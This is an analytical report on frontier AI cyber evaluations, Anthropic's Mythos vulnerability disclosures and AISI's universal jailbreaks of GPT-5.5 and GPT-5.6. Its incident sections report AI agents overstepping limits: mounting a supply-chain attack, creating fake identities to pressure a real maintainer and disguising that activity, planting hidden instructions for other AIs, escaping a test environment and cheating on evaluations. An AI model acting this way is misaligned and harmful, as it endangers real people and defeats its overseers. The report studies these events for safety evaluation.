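The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, which works out at about $2.30 per million. At that price, the full 100-million-token budget that AISI allowed on The Last Ones would cost about $230, an amount that would stop few attackers.

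AISI was also struck by how the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. None of the earlier ranges had produced this behaviour.

### An error in the router, and nobody on watch

A configuration error in the range's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. They could reach protected internal systems without first compromising the outward-facing machines.

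Zero Energy doesn't prove that the Astra models can get through a hardened company's outer defences, because the error let them skip that stage. The error weakens the finding about the internal network less, since the models still had to defeat protections there that AISI and its partners had designed to hold. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the range, so the error can't have made the task easy. A rerun with the router fixed would show how much the error helped.

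Zorz lists several other caveats from AISI's technical report. AISI had to turn off a Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials because it didn't work well with the layers of simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Both of these probably made the attack easier, although plenty of real companies are further behind on updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. Such systems build up in working companies and often give intruders a way in, so Zero Energy may well be harder than a typical target in this respect.

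The lack of defenders matters most. Zero Energy's machines had automated protection, but the company had no security operations centre, the team that watches a network for signs of an intrusion, and neither people nor AI responded to suspicious activity. A model that spends fifteen hours experimenting on an organisation's most sensitive systems would give a competent team many chances to notice it. The model might be able to avoid notice if it had to, but the test gave it no reason to try.

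*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, by the US research organisation RAND, argues that offensive cyber tests should include active defenders. AISI agrees, and said in April that it would build ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has some of these features.

The result could also underestimate the danger. AISI notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human steering the model could each have improved performance. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is what the standards for misuse mostly cover.

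### What the result does for OpenAI's rating

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, and AISI says the Zero Energy result supports that rating. The threshold covers models that can carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Zero Energy comes close to testing this directly, because the target was hardened, the goal was given in a single instruction, and the models had to find a path that nobody had planned. The router error weakens the evidence that the attack was end-to-end. A model can also qualify by developing zero-day exploits for many critical systems, but a test on one simulated company can't establish that.

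In supporting the rating, AISI supports the view that these models are dangerous. It tested them with their cyber safeguards disabled, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on. Twelve successes out of twelve therefore do not show whether the released product's safeguards would stop a member of the public from getting the same help. The separate tests in which AISI attacks the safeguards have to settle that question.

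The range results make a safeguard failure more serious. The model can take over a hardened network for $168, so a jailbreak that restored most of its ability would give attackers a capability that few of them have now.

Safeguards on the leading models may also protect the public only temporarily. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify to remove the safeguards. AISI estimated in July that these models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) covers tests on three newer ranges with stronger security than the early ones. An open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June. Neither completed AISI's hardest range. If the gap holds, a closed developer's safeguards can at best limit access to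 a given level of cyber skill for some months while defenders prepare.

### Tests that reached real people

AISI has tested models under permissive conditions to find out the most they can do. It switched off the developers' classifiers and, in some tests, gave the models access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have. Testing under these conditions went wrong in July 2026.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team found that an AI agent, a model that works through many steps of a task by itself, had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

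The agent had been working on a routine comparison of an old range with a new one. AISI had run the challenge 122 times with seven models. When it reviewed the records, it found that agents in 10 runs had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort.

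That agent was attempting a supply-chain attack, which means getting malicious code into software that other people use. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people, and left hidden instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might follow them.

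The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI admits that in several cases human vigilance narrowly prevented harm, and no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

Nobody had told the agents to do any of this; they were trying to finish the exercise. In some runs, an error in the instructions implied that the exercise had no solution within its intended limits, which may have pushed the agents towards worse ideas. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. AISI's evidence is mixed on whether the agents thought the people they contacted were real or part of the exercise.

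Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also reached real systems that summer. OpenAI reported that one of its agents had hacked an AI startup during testing. The startup, Hugging Face, hosts AI models and data for other developers. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the US consultancy Booz Allen, says the model found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into the startup's working network. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

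In its account of the AISI incident, Mobile Europe reported Anthropic's statement that Claude had hacked three organisations during an evaluation. By September, Anthropic had disclosed four incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

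OpenAI's model broke through the barrier, Anthropic left a hole in its own by mistake, and AISI's agents used a connection that AISI had opened deliberately.

### What this does to the scores

These incidents matter for the range results as well as for safety, because the intervals given above assume that each run is a fresh attempt. In AISI's July exercise, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used these. When agents in one run can use work from another, the runs aren't independent, and ten of them provide less information than ten separate attempts would. RAND saw something similar in its own tests, where one model used progress that a different model had already made.

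A model can also score in a way that the test was not meant to reward. A week before the incident, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. On a range with a planned route, an evaluator can tell from the record of a run whether the model left that route. Zero Energy has no planned route, so it is harder to distinguish cheating from good hacking. For example, AISI didn't intend the opening in the router, but a real attacker would have welcomed one.

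AISI has begun to audit its past evaluations in case it missed behaviour like that in the July incident. It also plans an independent review of the incident by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

### What changed before testing resumed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most testing. By then it had made three changes with support from the NCSC.

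The first change is that staff must now justify giving a model internet access, which the July exercise had simply allowed, and network controls limit what the model can reach. AISI says it was already using such controls in all its other evaluations.

AISI also monitors evaluations while they run, with systems that can flag or block actions outside the task. In July, the alarm came from its general security monitoring, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began. The runs were over within an hour of that alarm, so earlier detection would probably have prevented much of what happened.

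Finally, AISI changed how it designs the tests. Evaluators should now assume that a capable model may go beyond its task and limit in advance how far it could get. They also check that the intended solution works, so that a model doesn't spend days on an exercise it can't legitimately finish.

### Realism against containment

All these controls make the tests less realistic. Attackers can use the internet to download tools, look up documentation and deceive people, so a model tested without it may look less capable than it would be when attackers use it. How much this matters depends on what is being tested. If a model needs a standard tool, it can get it through a restricted connection, or the evaluators can install it beforehand, and the result should hardly change. But a test of whether a model can trick a software maintainer needs a maintainer, and AISI can't use a real one who hasn't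 agreed to it.

AISI has responded by simulating the people and projects too. In September it tested whether models would repeat the July behaviour in an artificial setting. GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects, but touched no real systems. AISI found that it carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

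Testing on simulated networks is much safer, and it allows enough repetitions to give a rate, which the July incident could not. But a model may behave differently if it can tell that the people are not real, and models can be good at working out where they are. In an AISI experiment published in April 2026, an AI agent inside a sealed-off test environment identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. A model that recognises a simulation might attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or behave better because somebody is watching. The 29.2% rate could therefore be too high or too low for the real internet, and AISI can no longer check it there.

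## Claude Mythos Preview and flaws that cannot yet be named

A cyber range tests a model on a network built for the purpose. In April 2026, Anthropic published evidence that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish one of AISI's ranges, had also found flaws in widely used software. Outsiders could check very little of this evidence, because maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws and publishing the details would have helped attackers exploit them.

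The evidence concerns what the model can do, not whether safeguards hold. It still matters for claims about misuse because Anthropic used it to justify its first and bluntest safeguard, withholding the model from public sale.

### How the search worked

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off environment without internet access, and ask the model in one paragraph to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code, runs the program to test its guesses, and either reports that it found nothing or writes up a flaw with a proof-of-concept exploit. Many copies work in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the files the model ranks as most likely to contain a flaw. A final copy reads each report and filters out the trivial ones.

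Testing a model on zero-days prevents it from relying on memorised solutions, a known problem with hacking puzzles. The researchers also focused on memory-handling errors, partly because an automatic tool can confirm them almost perfectly. No such tool exists for logic flaws, where a program does what its code specifies but not what its designers intended, so claims about logic flaws depend much more on human review.

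### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic said it had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It could describe only a few. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. The most serious was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD (CVE-2026-4747) that let an outsider take complete control of certain servers. Carlini and colleagues say that the model found this flaw and wrote a working exploit with no human help after the first request.

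A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced a 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

The post also reports that after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, the model had not managed to exploit any of the kernel's flaws remotely. It did write nearly a dozen exploits that chained two to four flaws to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

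The improvement over earlier models was greatest in writing exploits. Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model, to exploit flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla, the browser's developer, later fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so these exploits wouldn't have been enough to take over a real user's computer. In another test, with one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took full control of none.

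### Telling the maintainers first

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers and gives them a fixed time to repair it before publishing it. The deadline gives maintainers more reason to fix the flaw because they can't keep it secret forever.

Anthropic's 2026 policy set a 90-day disclosure deadline, and the company generally waited another 45 days after a fix before publishing full technical details, so that users could install the update. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadline to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. Maintainers who are making progress can get two more weeks, and the target is seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. Outsiders will be able to check Anthropic's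 claims sooner, but volunteer maintainers will have less time to repair their software.

When the April post appeared, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify, and they used cryptography to partly address the problem.

### Committing to a document nobody can read

The post contains fifteen hashes, which work as sealed commitments to reports and exploits that Anthropic was withholding:

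1. Anthropic writes a report on a flaw and saves it as a file.
2. It puts the file through SHA-3, a public mathematical function that turns a file of any length into a short string, here 56 characters long. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one.
3. It publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the report, so attackers learn nothing.
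4. Once the disclosure period is over, it publishes the report. Anyone can put it through SHA-3 and compare the result with the string from April.

If the strings match, Anthropic had this exact document when it published the hash. It can't have written or changed the report afterwards, because finding two files that share a hash of this length would take about 2^112 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

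Anthropic later extended the method to a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what each hashed document contains, including the affected software version, the severity ratings at the time, and steps for reproducing the flaw. Besides comparing hashes, an outsider can use these details to get the old version and test whether the flaw is real.

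Before the reveal, a hash proves almost nothing. Carlini and colleagues point out that the files behind theirs could be empty. Even a successful reveal leaves a good deal open:

- **Severity.** The hash proves that somebody rated a flaw "critical" at the time, not that the rating was right.
- **Selection.** A developer could commit to many guesses and draw attention only to the good ones. Anthropic never removes a hash from the ledger, so outsiders can at least count the withdrawn entries, but an entry withdrawn before its reveal shows only a hash and a date.
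- **Human help.** The listed contents include no field for which model found the flaw and no log of its run. In the browser work, Anthropic's researchers helped the model make some of its exploits more severe, and a hash of the finished exploit can't show how much they contributed.
- **Dates.** The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. To prove the date independently, somebody has to have saved a copy of the ledger.

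For a claim about an autonomous model, the most important gap in the evidence is how much people helped, and the maintainers' confirmations don't show that. FreeBSD's advisories credit "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic", according to a list by AISLE, a security company that competes with Anthropic in finding flaws. The advisories confirm that the flaws were real but don't show how people and the model divided the work. A complete, independently checked log of the run would be the natural way to show this.

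### What reviewers and maintainers confirmed

Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count of its findings in open-source software on its disclosure dashboard. The table compares the November figures with May figures from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
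| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The November figures include flaws found by other Claude models, so they can't all count as evidence about Mythos Preview.

Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, objected that nobody could tell whether Anthropic's showcased examples were representative without knowing how many false alarms the model's unfiltered output contained. The 94.2% figure partly answers this. It comes from six security firms that Anthropic engaged, which had reviewed about a sixth of the candidates, starting with the more severe ones. The other five-sixths could well contain a higher share of false alarms. The figure also includes real flaws that somebody had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

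In April Anthropic said that professionals were validating every report before it went out. By November it had sent maintainers 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63%) without the outside firms' check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. According to the dashboard, these reports may include false positives.

The model's severity ratings matched those of human reviewers less often than early results suggested. In April, reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports, and came within one level in 98%. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, covers 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers found 1,587 of them real but rated only 1,094 of those high or critical. They therefore downgraded 31% of the real flaws, so exact agreement on these was at most 69%. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, since sampling error on 198 reports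 gives a range of only about 84% to 93%. Perhaps the first reports sent for review were the clearest cases. The April post's estimate of how many severe flaws were waiting relied on the 89% figure, so it was too high.

A fix is better evidence than a reviewer's opinion, because a maintainer has to spend time on it. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that it found in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. By contrast, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester, recounts that a scan of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, found only one low-severity flaw, and that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, called Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". The essay replies that curl is small in scope and that its developers and other AI tools had already searched it thoroughly.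 That seems fair, but it also means that the number of flaws found depends heavily on which software the model scans.

An outsider has already used the ledger to catch mistakes. About three weeks after it opened, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported that CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD flaw at the centre of the April post, was missing. It is now on the dashboard's public list. Garrity also found that ten undisclosed findings had passed the 90-day deadline and that the severity ratings came without the measurements behind them. In November Anthropic reduced three of its totals, mainly because many findings had turned out to be duplicates.

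### Could weaker models find the same flaws?

Soon after the announcement, AISLE argued that much of the work didn't need Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports giving eight small or cheap models the function containing the FreeBSD flaw. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model recovered the whole explanation. Fort concluded that the system around a model, which decides where to look and checks the results, matters more than the model.

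Someone had already found the right function for the models, and Fort says the experiment doesn't show that small models can find and exploit the flaw by themselves. A critic then suggested giving the models the repaired code. Fort tried this with six of them, three times each, and in 12 of the 18 runs they reported a flaw that was no longer there. A model that reports flaws in most code will also report one in vulnerable code, so finding the flaw eight times out of eight is less impressive than it sounds.

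In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells tools for finding flaws, gave five other models the whole file instead of one function, with eight attempts each. None gave a fully correct account of either flaw. GPT-5.4 came closest on FreeBSD, where it identified the right function and part of the problem in two of its eight attempts. The models did better when Semgrep narrowed the task to the function.

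Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* complicates this reply. Vidoc, another vendor, gave the models the right file but had them divide it into chunks themselves, then sent a separate agent to each chunk. Opus 4.6, which had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts, found it in all three of Vidoc's. GPT-5.4 still missed it every time. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and one in Botan, a cryptography library, but only partly succeeded on FFmpeg and wolfSSL, another cryptography library. So Fort was right that the surrounding system can make a large difference. But Vidoc's verdicts record only whether the models found the target flaw, not how many false alarms they raised.

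False alarms limit the use of cheap, small models on a larger scale. In AISLE's *System Over Model*, small models found the FreeBSD flaw without hand-picked code. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar then ran the same pipeline on about 50 files with two open-weight models. The pipeline found the flaw again but buried it among false positives. An attacker or maintainer given that list would still have most of the work to do.

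Mythos Preview isn't the best tool for every search either. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked it 15th of 17 set-ups at finding one class of web flaw, though Mythos Preview was set up to look for many classes at once and Semgrep graded it differently from the others.

None of these replications built a complete exploit. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's main concern was the model's ability to build complete exploit chains from the flaws it found. The public evidence of an advance is stronger for building exploits than for finding flaws. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. According to the penetration tester's essay, it reached the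 most severe level on 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5. Anthropic supported the development of ExploitBench. The critics have therefore shown that Anthropic's lead in finding flaws was smaller than the announcement suggested, but they haven't shown this for exploits.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic initially restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it had no better safeguard ready. In May it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to stop serious misuse of such a model. The system card, in a passage quoted in the penetration tester's essay, gives the model's cyber skills as the main reason for not making it generally available.

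In April, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It wanted to give defenders a head start before other developers had equally capable models. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026) and moved members into a wider trusted-access programme with three tiers in October.

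At first, partners had to keep what they found confidential. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that Anthropic dropped this rule after critics argued that it left smaller organisations exposed. The rule had also kept partners from confirming or disputing Anthropic's claims in public.

To show that the restriction works, Anthropic would need evidence that attackers have not gained access to the model. It could publish the number of accounts it has suspended and let an outside auditor inspect the access logs. Each new partner adds accounts that attackers could steal, so Anthropic would need to update this evidence whenever it expands access.

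It would also have to show that defenders used the head start. The figures on this are discouraging. On 2 November, seven months after the announcement, Anthropic knew of patches for 12% of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The open-weight model that AISI reported on a month later roughly matched Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview. The 12% is probably an underestimate, because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it and many reports were recent. It also leaves out what partners fixed in their own software. But a patch protects only those who install it, and the dashboard doesn't measure how many people do.

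It is hardest to establish what would have happened without the restriction. Withholding one model protects less if other people keep finding the same flaws with other tools. Garrity noticed several ledger entries where the patch was older than Anthropic's report, and mentions an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. As Anthropic reveals more entries, outsiders could count how often somebody else found or exploited a flaw while its maintainers were still fixing it.

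## GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6: safeguards broken and repairs retested

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the market because it had no safeguards it trusted. OpenAI sold its strongest models to the public in spring and summer 2026 and relied on safeguards to limit misuse. AISI attacked the safeguards on two of these models, GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 by early July, and found universal jailbreaks for both. OpenAI made repairs each time, but the public evidence that they worked is weaker than the evidence of the jailbreaks.

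### Six hours on GPT-5.5

In six hours, AISI's experts developed a jailbreak that got prohibited help from GPT-5.5 on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agentic tasks. The model would be useful to attackers, since it had just become the second to finish AISI's simulated company network. AISI could not check the repairs to the safeguards because of a configuration issue in the version OpenAI provided, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

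The repairs may have stopped the jailbreak completely, but nobody has shown that it fails on the publicly released version, or how long AISI would have needed to find another.

Other outside experts had also attacked the cyber safeguards, and OpenAI reports that the final launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from those campaigns. This result doesn't cover AISI's jailbreak, which came from a separate test, or any findings that OpenAI considered unverified or less severe.

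It is also unclear how universal the jailbreak was. OpenAI chose the queries and didn't publish how many there were, so "every query" could mean ten or several hundred.

### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work with most of the leading AI developers, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe. It is much more useful than a trick that produces one bad answer, because someone who has it can keep getting accurate, harmful help through a process that takes many interactions with the model.

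OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) relies on the same distinction. OpenAI argues that a model gives attackers meaningful help only over dozens or hundreds of turns. If each turn needed its own jailbreak, the model would do worse work and the attacker's costs would grow exponentially.

Whether the attacker's effort grows that fast depends on what happens after a block. Suppose a task takes 100 turns and each turn has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards. If a single block ends the attempt, only about one attempt in 38,000 succeeds. If the attacker can repeat the blocked turn, the task takes about 111 turns instead of 100, which is little deterrent. Account enforcement can make the first case more realistic, because an attacker who triggers many blocks may lose the account. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on how quickly the company acts against accounts, and it doesn't publish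 its enforcement thresholds.

### GPT-5.6: a jailbreak in every round

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models, of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI rated all three "High" for cybersecurity, one level below the "Critical" rating it later gave GPT-6 Astra. Sol and Terra, the middle model, also have a new kind of classifier that monitors patterns inside the model while it writes. If the patterns look dangerous, the system pauses the answer and runs a second check before either continuing or blocking it.

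AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds. It reported the jailbreaks it found, OpenAI changed the system, and AISI attacked again. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round up to launch, often within hours.

A jailbreak can make a model less capable and therefore less useful to an attacker. AISI's jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's skill on public benchmarks of offensive cybersecurity, and some also let it complete long agentic tasks in vulnerability discovery and exploit development. OpenAI gives no scores for either finding, so outsiders can't tell whether the model lost any skill on the long tasks. In AISI's separate capability tests, Sol finished The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts, so even a jailbreak that somewhat reduced the model's skill could be useful against a small, weakly defended company.

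Readers learned about these jailbreaks only in July. On 26 June, at the US government's request, OpenAI released the models to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published that day, reported that the repaired safeguards had cut an automated attack's success rate to 0%. Its section on safeguards did not mention any jailbreaks found by AISI or by the private firms that had been testing since 3 June. OpenAI had promised a fuller card for the general release, and the July card did include the jailbreaks, but by then the most favourable result had been public for two weeks without the least favourable one.

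OpenAI justified releasing the models widely by arguing that broad access would help defenders more than attackers, because the models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks on hardened targets. It expects that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model and wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to find them. AISI found jailbreaks within hours, which doesn't fit that aim well unless AISI's privileged access explains most of the speed.

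### How much the inside access helped

AISI's testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's safeguard policies and the reasoning of the model that decides what to block. They also immediately saw how the classifiers labelled each attempt. Ordinary attackers have none of this information, so they would probably achieve less in the few hours AISI took. GPT-5.6 Sol's clean result in tests by the research organisation FAR.AI, whose testers had no inside access, is consistent with this.

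On the other hand, the access only helps with finding a jailbreak. Once somebody has found one, people without the access may be able to use it too. OpenAI gave similar access to four private red-teaming firms to let them probe likely weak points more systematically than an ordinary account allows. If they find a weakness before launch, OpenAI can repair it before criminals discover it.

OpenAI could estimate how much longer an outsider would take by having two equally skilled teams attack the same version, one with inside access and one without. No such comparison is public for GPT-5.6.

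### What 700,000 GPU-hours found

OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The search used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years. OpenAI then tried the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. An attempt counted as a success only if the attacker solved the task and got past all the safeguards, which could take hundreds of tool calls.

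| Condition | CyberGym success rate |
|---|---|
| Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, safeguards on, before repairs | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, safeguards on, after repairs | 0% |

The first two rows show that the model kept almost all of its skill when jailbroken. The third shows that the safeguards already stopped most of the attack before the repairs, although a 10% success rate is still useful to someone who can try many targets.

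The 0% applies only to this attack, and even here the true rate could be slightly above zero. For example, no successes in 100 tasks would be compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. More seriously, a real attacker would change the attack once it stopped working. Running the whole search again on the repaired system and reporting the best attack found would be more informative. OpenAI says it will keep searching during deployment, but neither card gives such a result.

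GPU-hours measure how much OpenAI searched, not how hard a jailbreak is to find. AISI's experts found theirs within hours, while the best attack from 80 chip-years of automated search had a success rate of only 10%. The results aren't directly comparable, because AISI may have attacked other versions and OpenAI gives no success rate for AISI's jailbreaks. Still, skilled people evidently find jailbreaks that a very large automated search can miss.

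### Fixing an attack and fixing the weakness behind it

OpenAI says it responds to each reported jailbreak by reproducing the attack, changing the safeguards to stop it, and testing again. It says it had mitigated everything the four private firms found before launch. It is more cautious about AISI's jailbreaks, saying only that it "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific ones reported. It doesn't say that AISI confirmed the repairs.

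Passing the last step may only mean that the reported attack no longer works. For example, if a fraudster's message gets through an email filter, the filter's owner can block that exact message, and the filter will then pass a retest with the same message. But a reworded version could still get through, because the filter doesn't recognise the fraud itself. To test whether the owner has fixed that weakness, somebody has to send new versions that the owner hasn't seen.

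The results for GPT-5.6 suggest that OpenAI's repairs mostly stopped individual attacks. AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks after OpenAI responded to earlier ones, and it expected further red-teaming to find similar ones. A more favourable explanation is that each repair removed a real weakness from a system that had many. If so, AISI should have needed longer to find a jailbreak in each successive round, but OpenAI doesn't report times by round.

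OpenAI's tests of its monitoring system are better evidence of general weaknesses because they don't depend on a particular attack. On deliberately difficult examples, the system caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases and 94.8% of biological ones. The test sets differ and neither represents normal traffic, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. OpenAI also found that its reasoning monitor, the model that makes the final decision to block, performed about as well as GPT-5.5's.

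Training improved the model's own compliance with OpenAI's cyber policy, which rose from 92.8% for GPT-5.5 to 98.1% for Sol on a test set based on real usage. But AISI's jailbreaks got past the trained refusals and the monitors together.

### What a retest must hold constant

To check whether a repair stops a reported attack, testers should repeat the attack with the same model, requests and grading rules, changing only the safeguards. If the success rate falls from 10% to 0%, they can credit the repair. To check whether the repair also fixed the underlying weakness, testers with the same skill, access and available time as before need to look for new attacks. If finding one takes them much longer, the safeguards have probably improved.

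The second comparison is harder to keep fair because testers learn. OpenAI says its private red-teamers build up knowledge over many launches, and AISI's testers presumably do too. If AISI's testers need six hours for one version and six hours for the next, the safeguards may have become stronger while the testers became better. A fresh team of similar skill would help separate the two effects.

A retest should also measure how many legitimate requests the safeguards block. OpenAI says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It admits that this causes friction for harmless users and lets them retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Without a count of wrongly blocked requests, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from detecting harmful requests more accurately.

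Both kinds of retest must use the version that the company will release. The check on GPT-5.5 did not meet this requirement, and the GPT-5.6 cards raise a milder version of the same problem. Between June and July, the monitoring system's overall score on cyber cases fell from 81.6% to 80.6%, while its score on prompts alone rose from 71.6% to 74.9%, so OpenAI had probably changed either the system or the test. The automated attack results are identical in both cards, so the July card probably repeats the June result. If so, the 0% may not describe the exact safeguards that the public received.

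OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August update, describes new versions of Sol and Luna, the smallest model, for ChatGPT. The July versions stayed in use in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, so each name now refers to two models. OpenAI gave the new models the safeguards developed for the old ones. It published refusal scores for the new models but no new jailbreak tests by outsiders. On cyber requests, the new Sol scored 99.9% on the test set based on real usage, up from 98.1% for the old one, and 98.2% on an artificial set, down from 99.8%.

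These scores cover only the model's own refusals. OpenAI explained in July that the classifiers that monitor Sol's internal patterns have to be trained and tuned separately for each model because the patterns differ. A jailbreak test of the July version of Sol therefore can't show how well these classifiers work on the August version.

### From minutes to hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives earlier figures to compare with the six hours for GPT-5.5. AISI had by then found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested, but the work was taking longer. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in one model, while the attack on another model released six months later took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute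 gives clearest picture yet*, described "huge strides" in safeguards but acknowledged that every system could still be bypassed.

Those two tests covered biological misuse, which companies defend against most heavily. AISI found much less progress in other areas, and jailbreaking the same model for non-biological requests took far less expert time. One reason is that some classifiers target only one kind of misuse. AISI also suggests that safeguards are easier to build where there are few harmless uses to protect, which makes cybersecurity harder to safeguard.

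A cyber jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours, close to the best biological result from the year before. This suggests progress, but only weakly, because the targets, the requests and possibly the testers' access were different. For GPT-5.6, the only public figure is "often within hours", which could mean more or less than six. It is therefore unclear from public figures whether OpenAI's cyber safeguards became harder to break between April and July.

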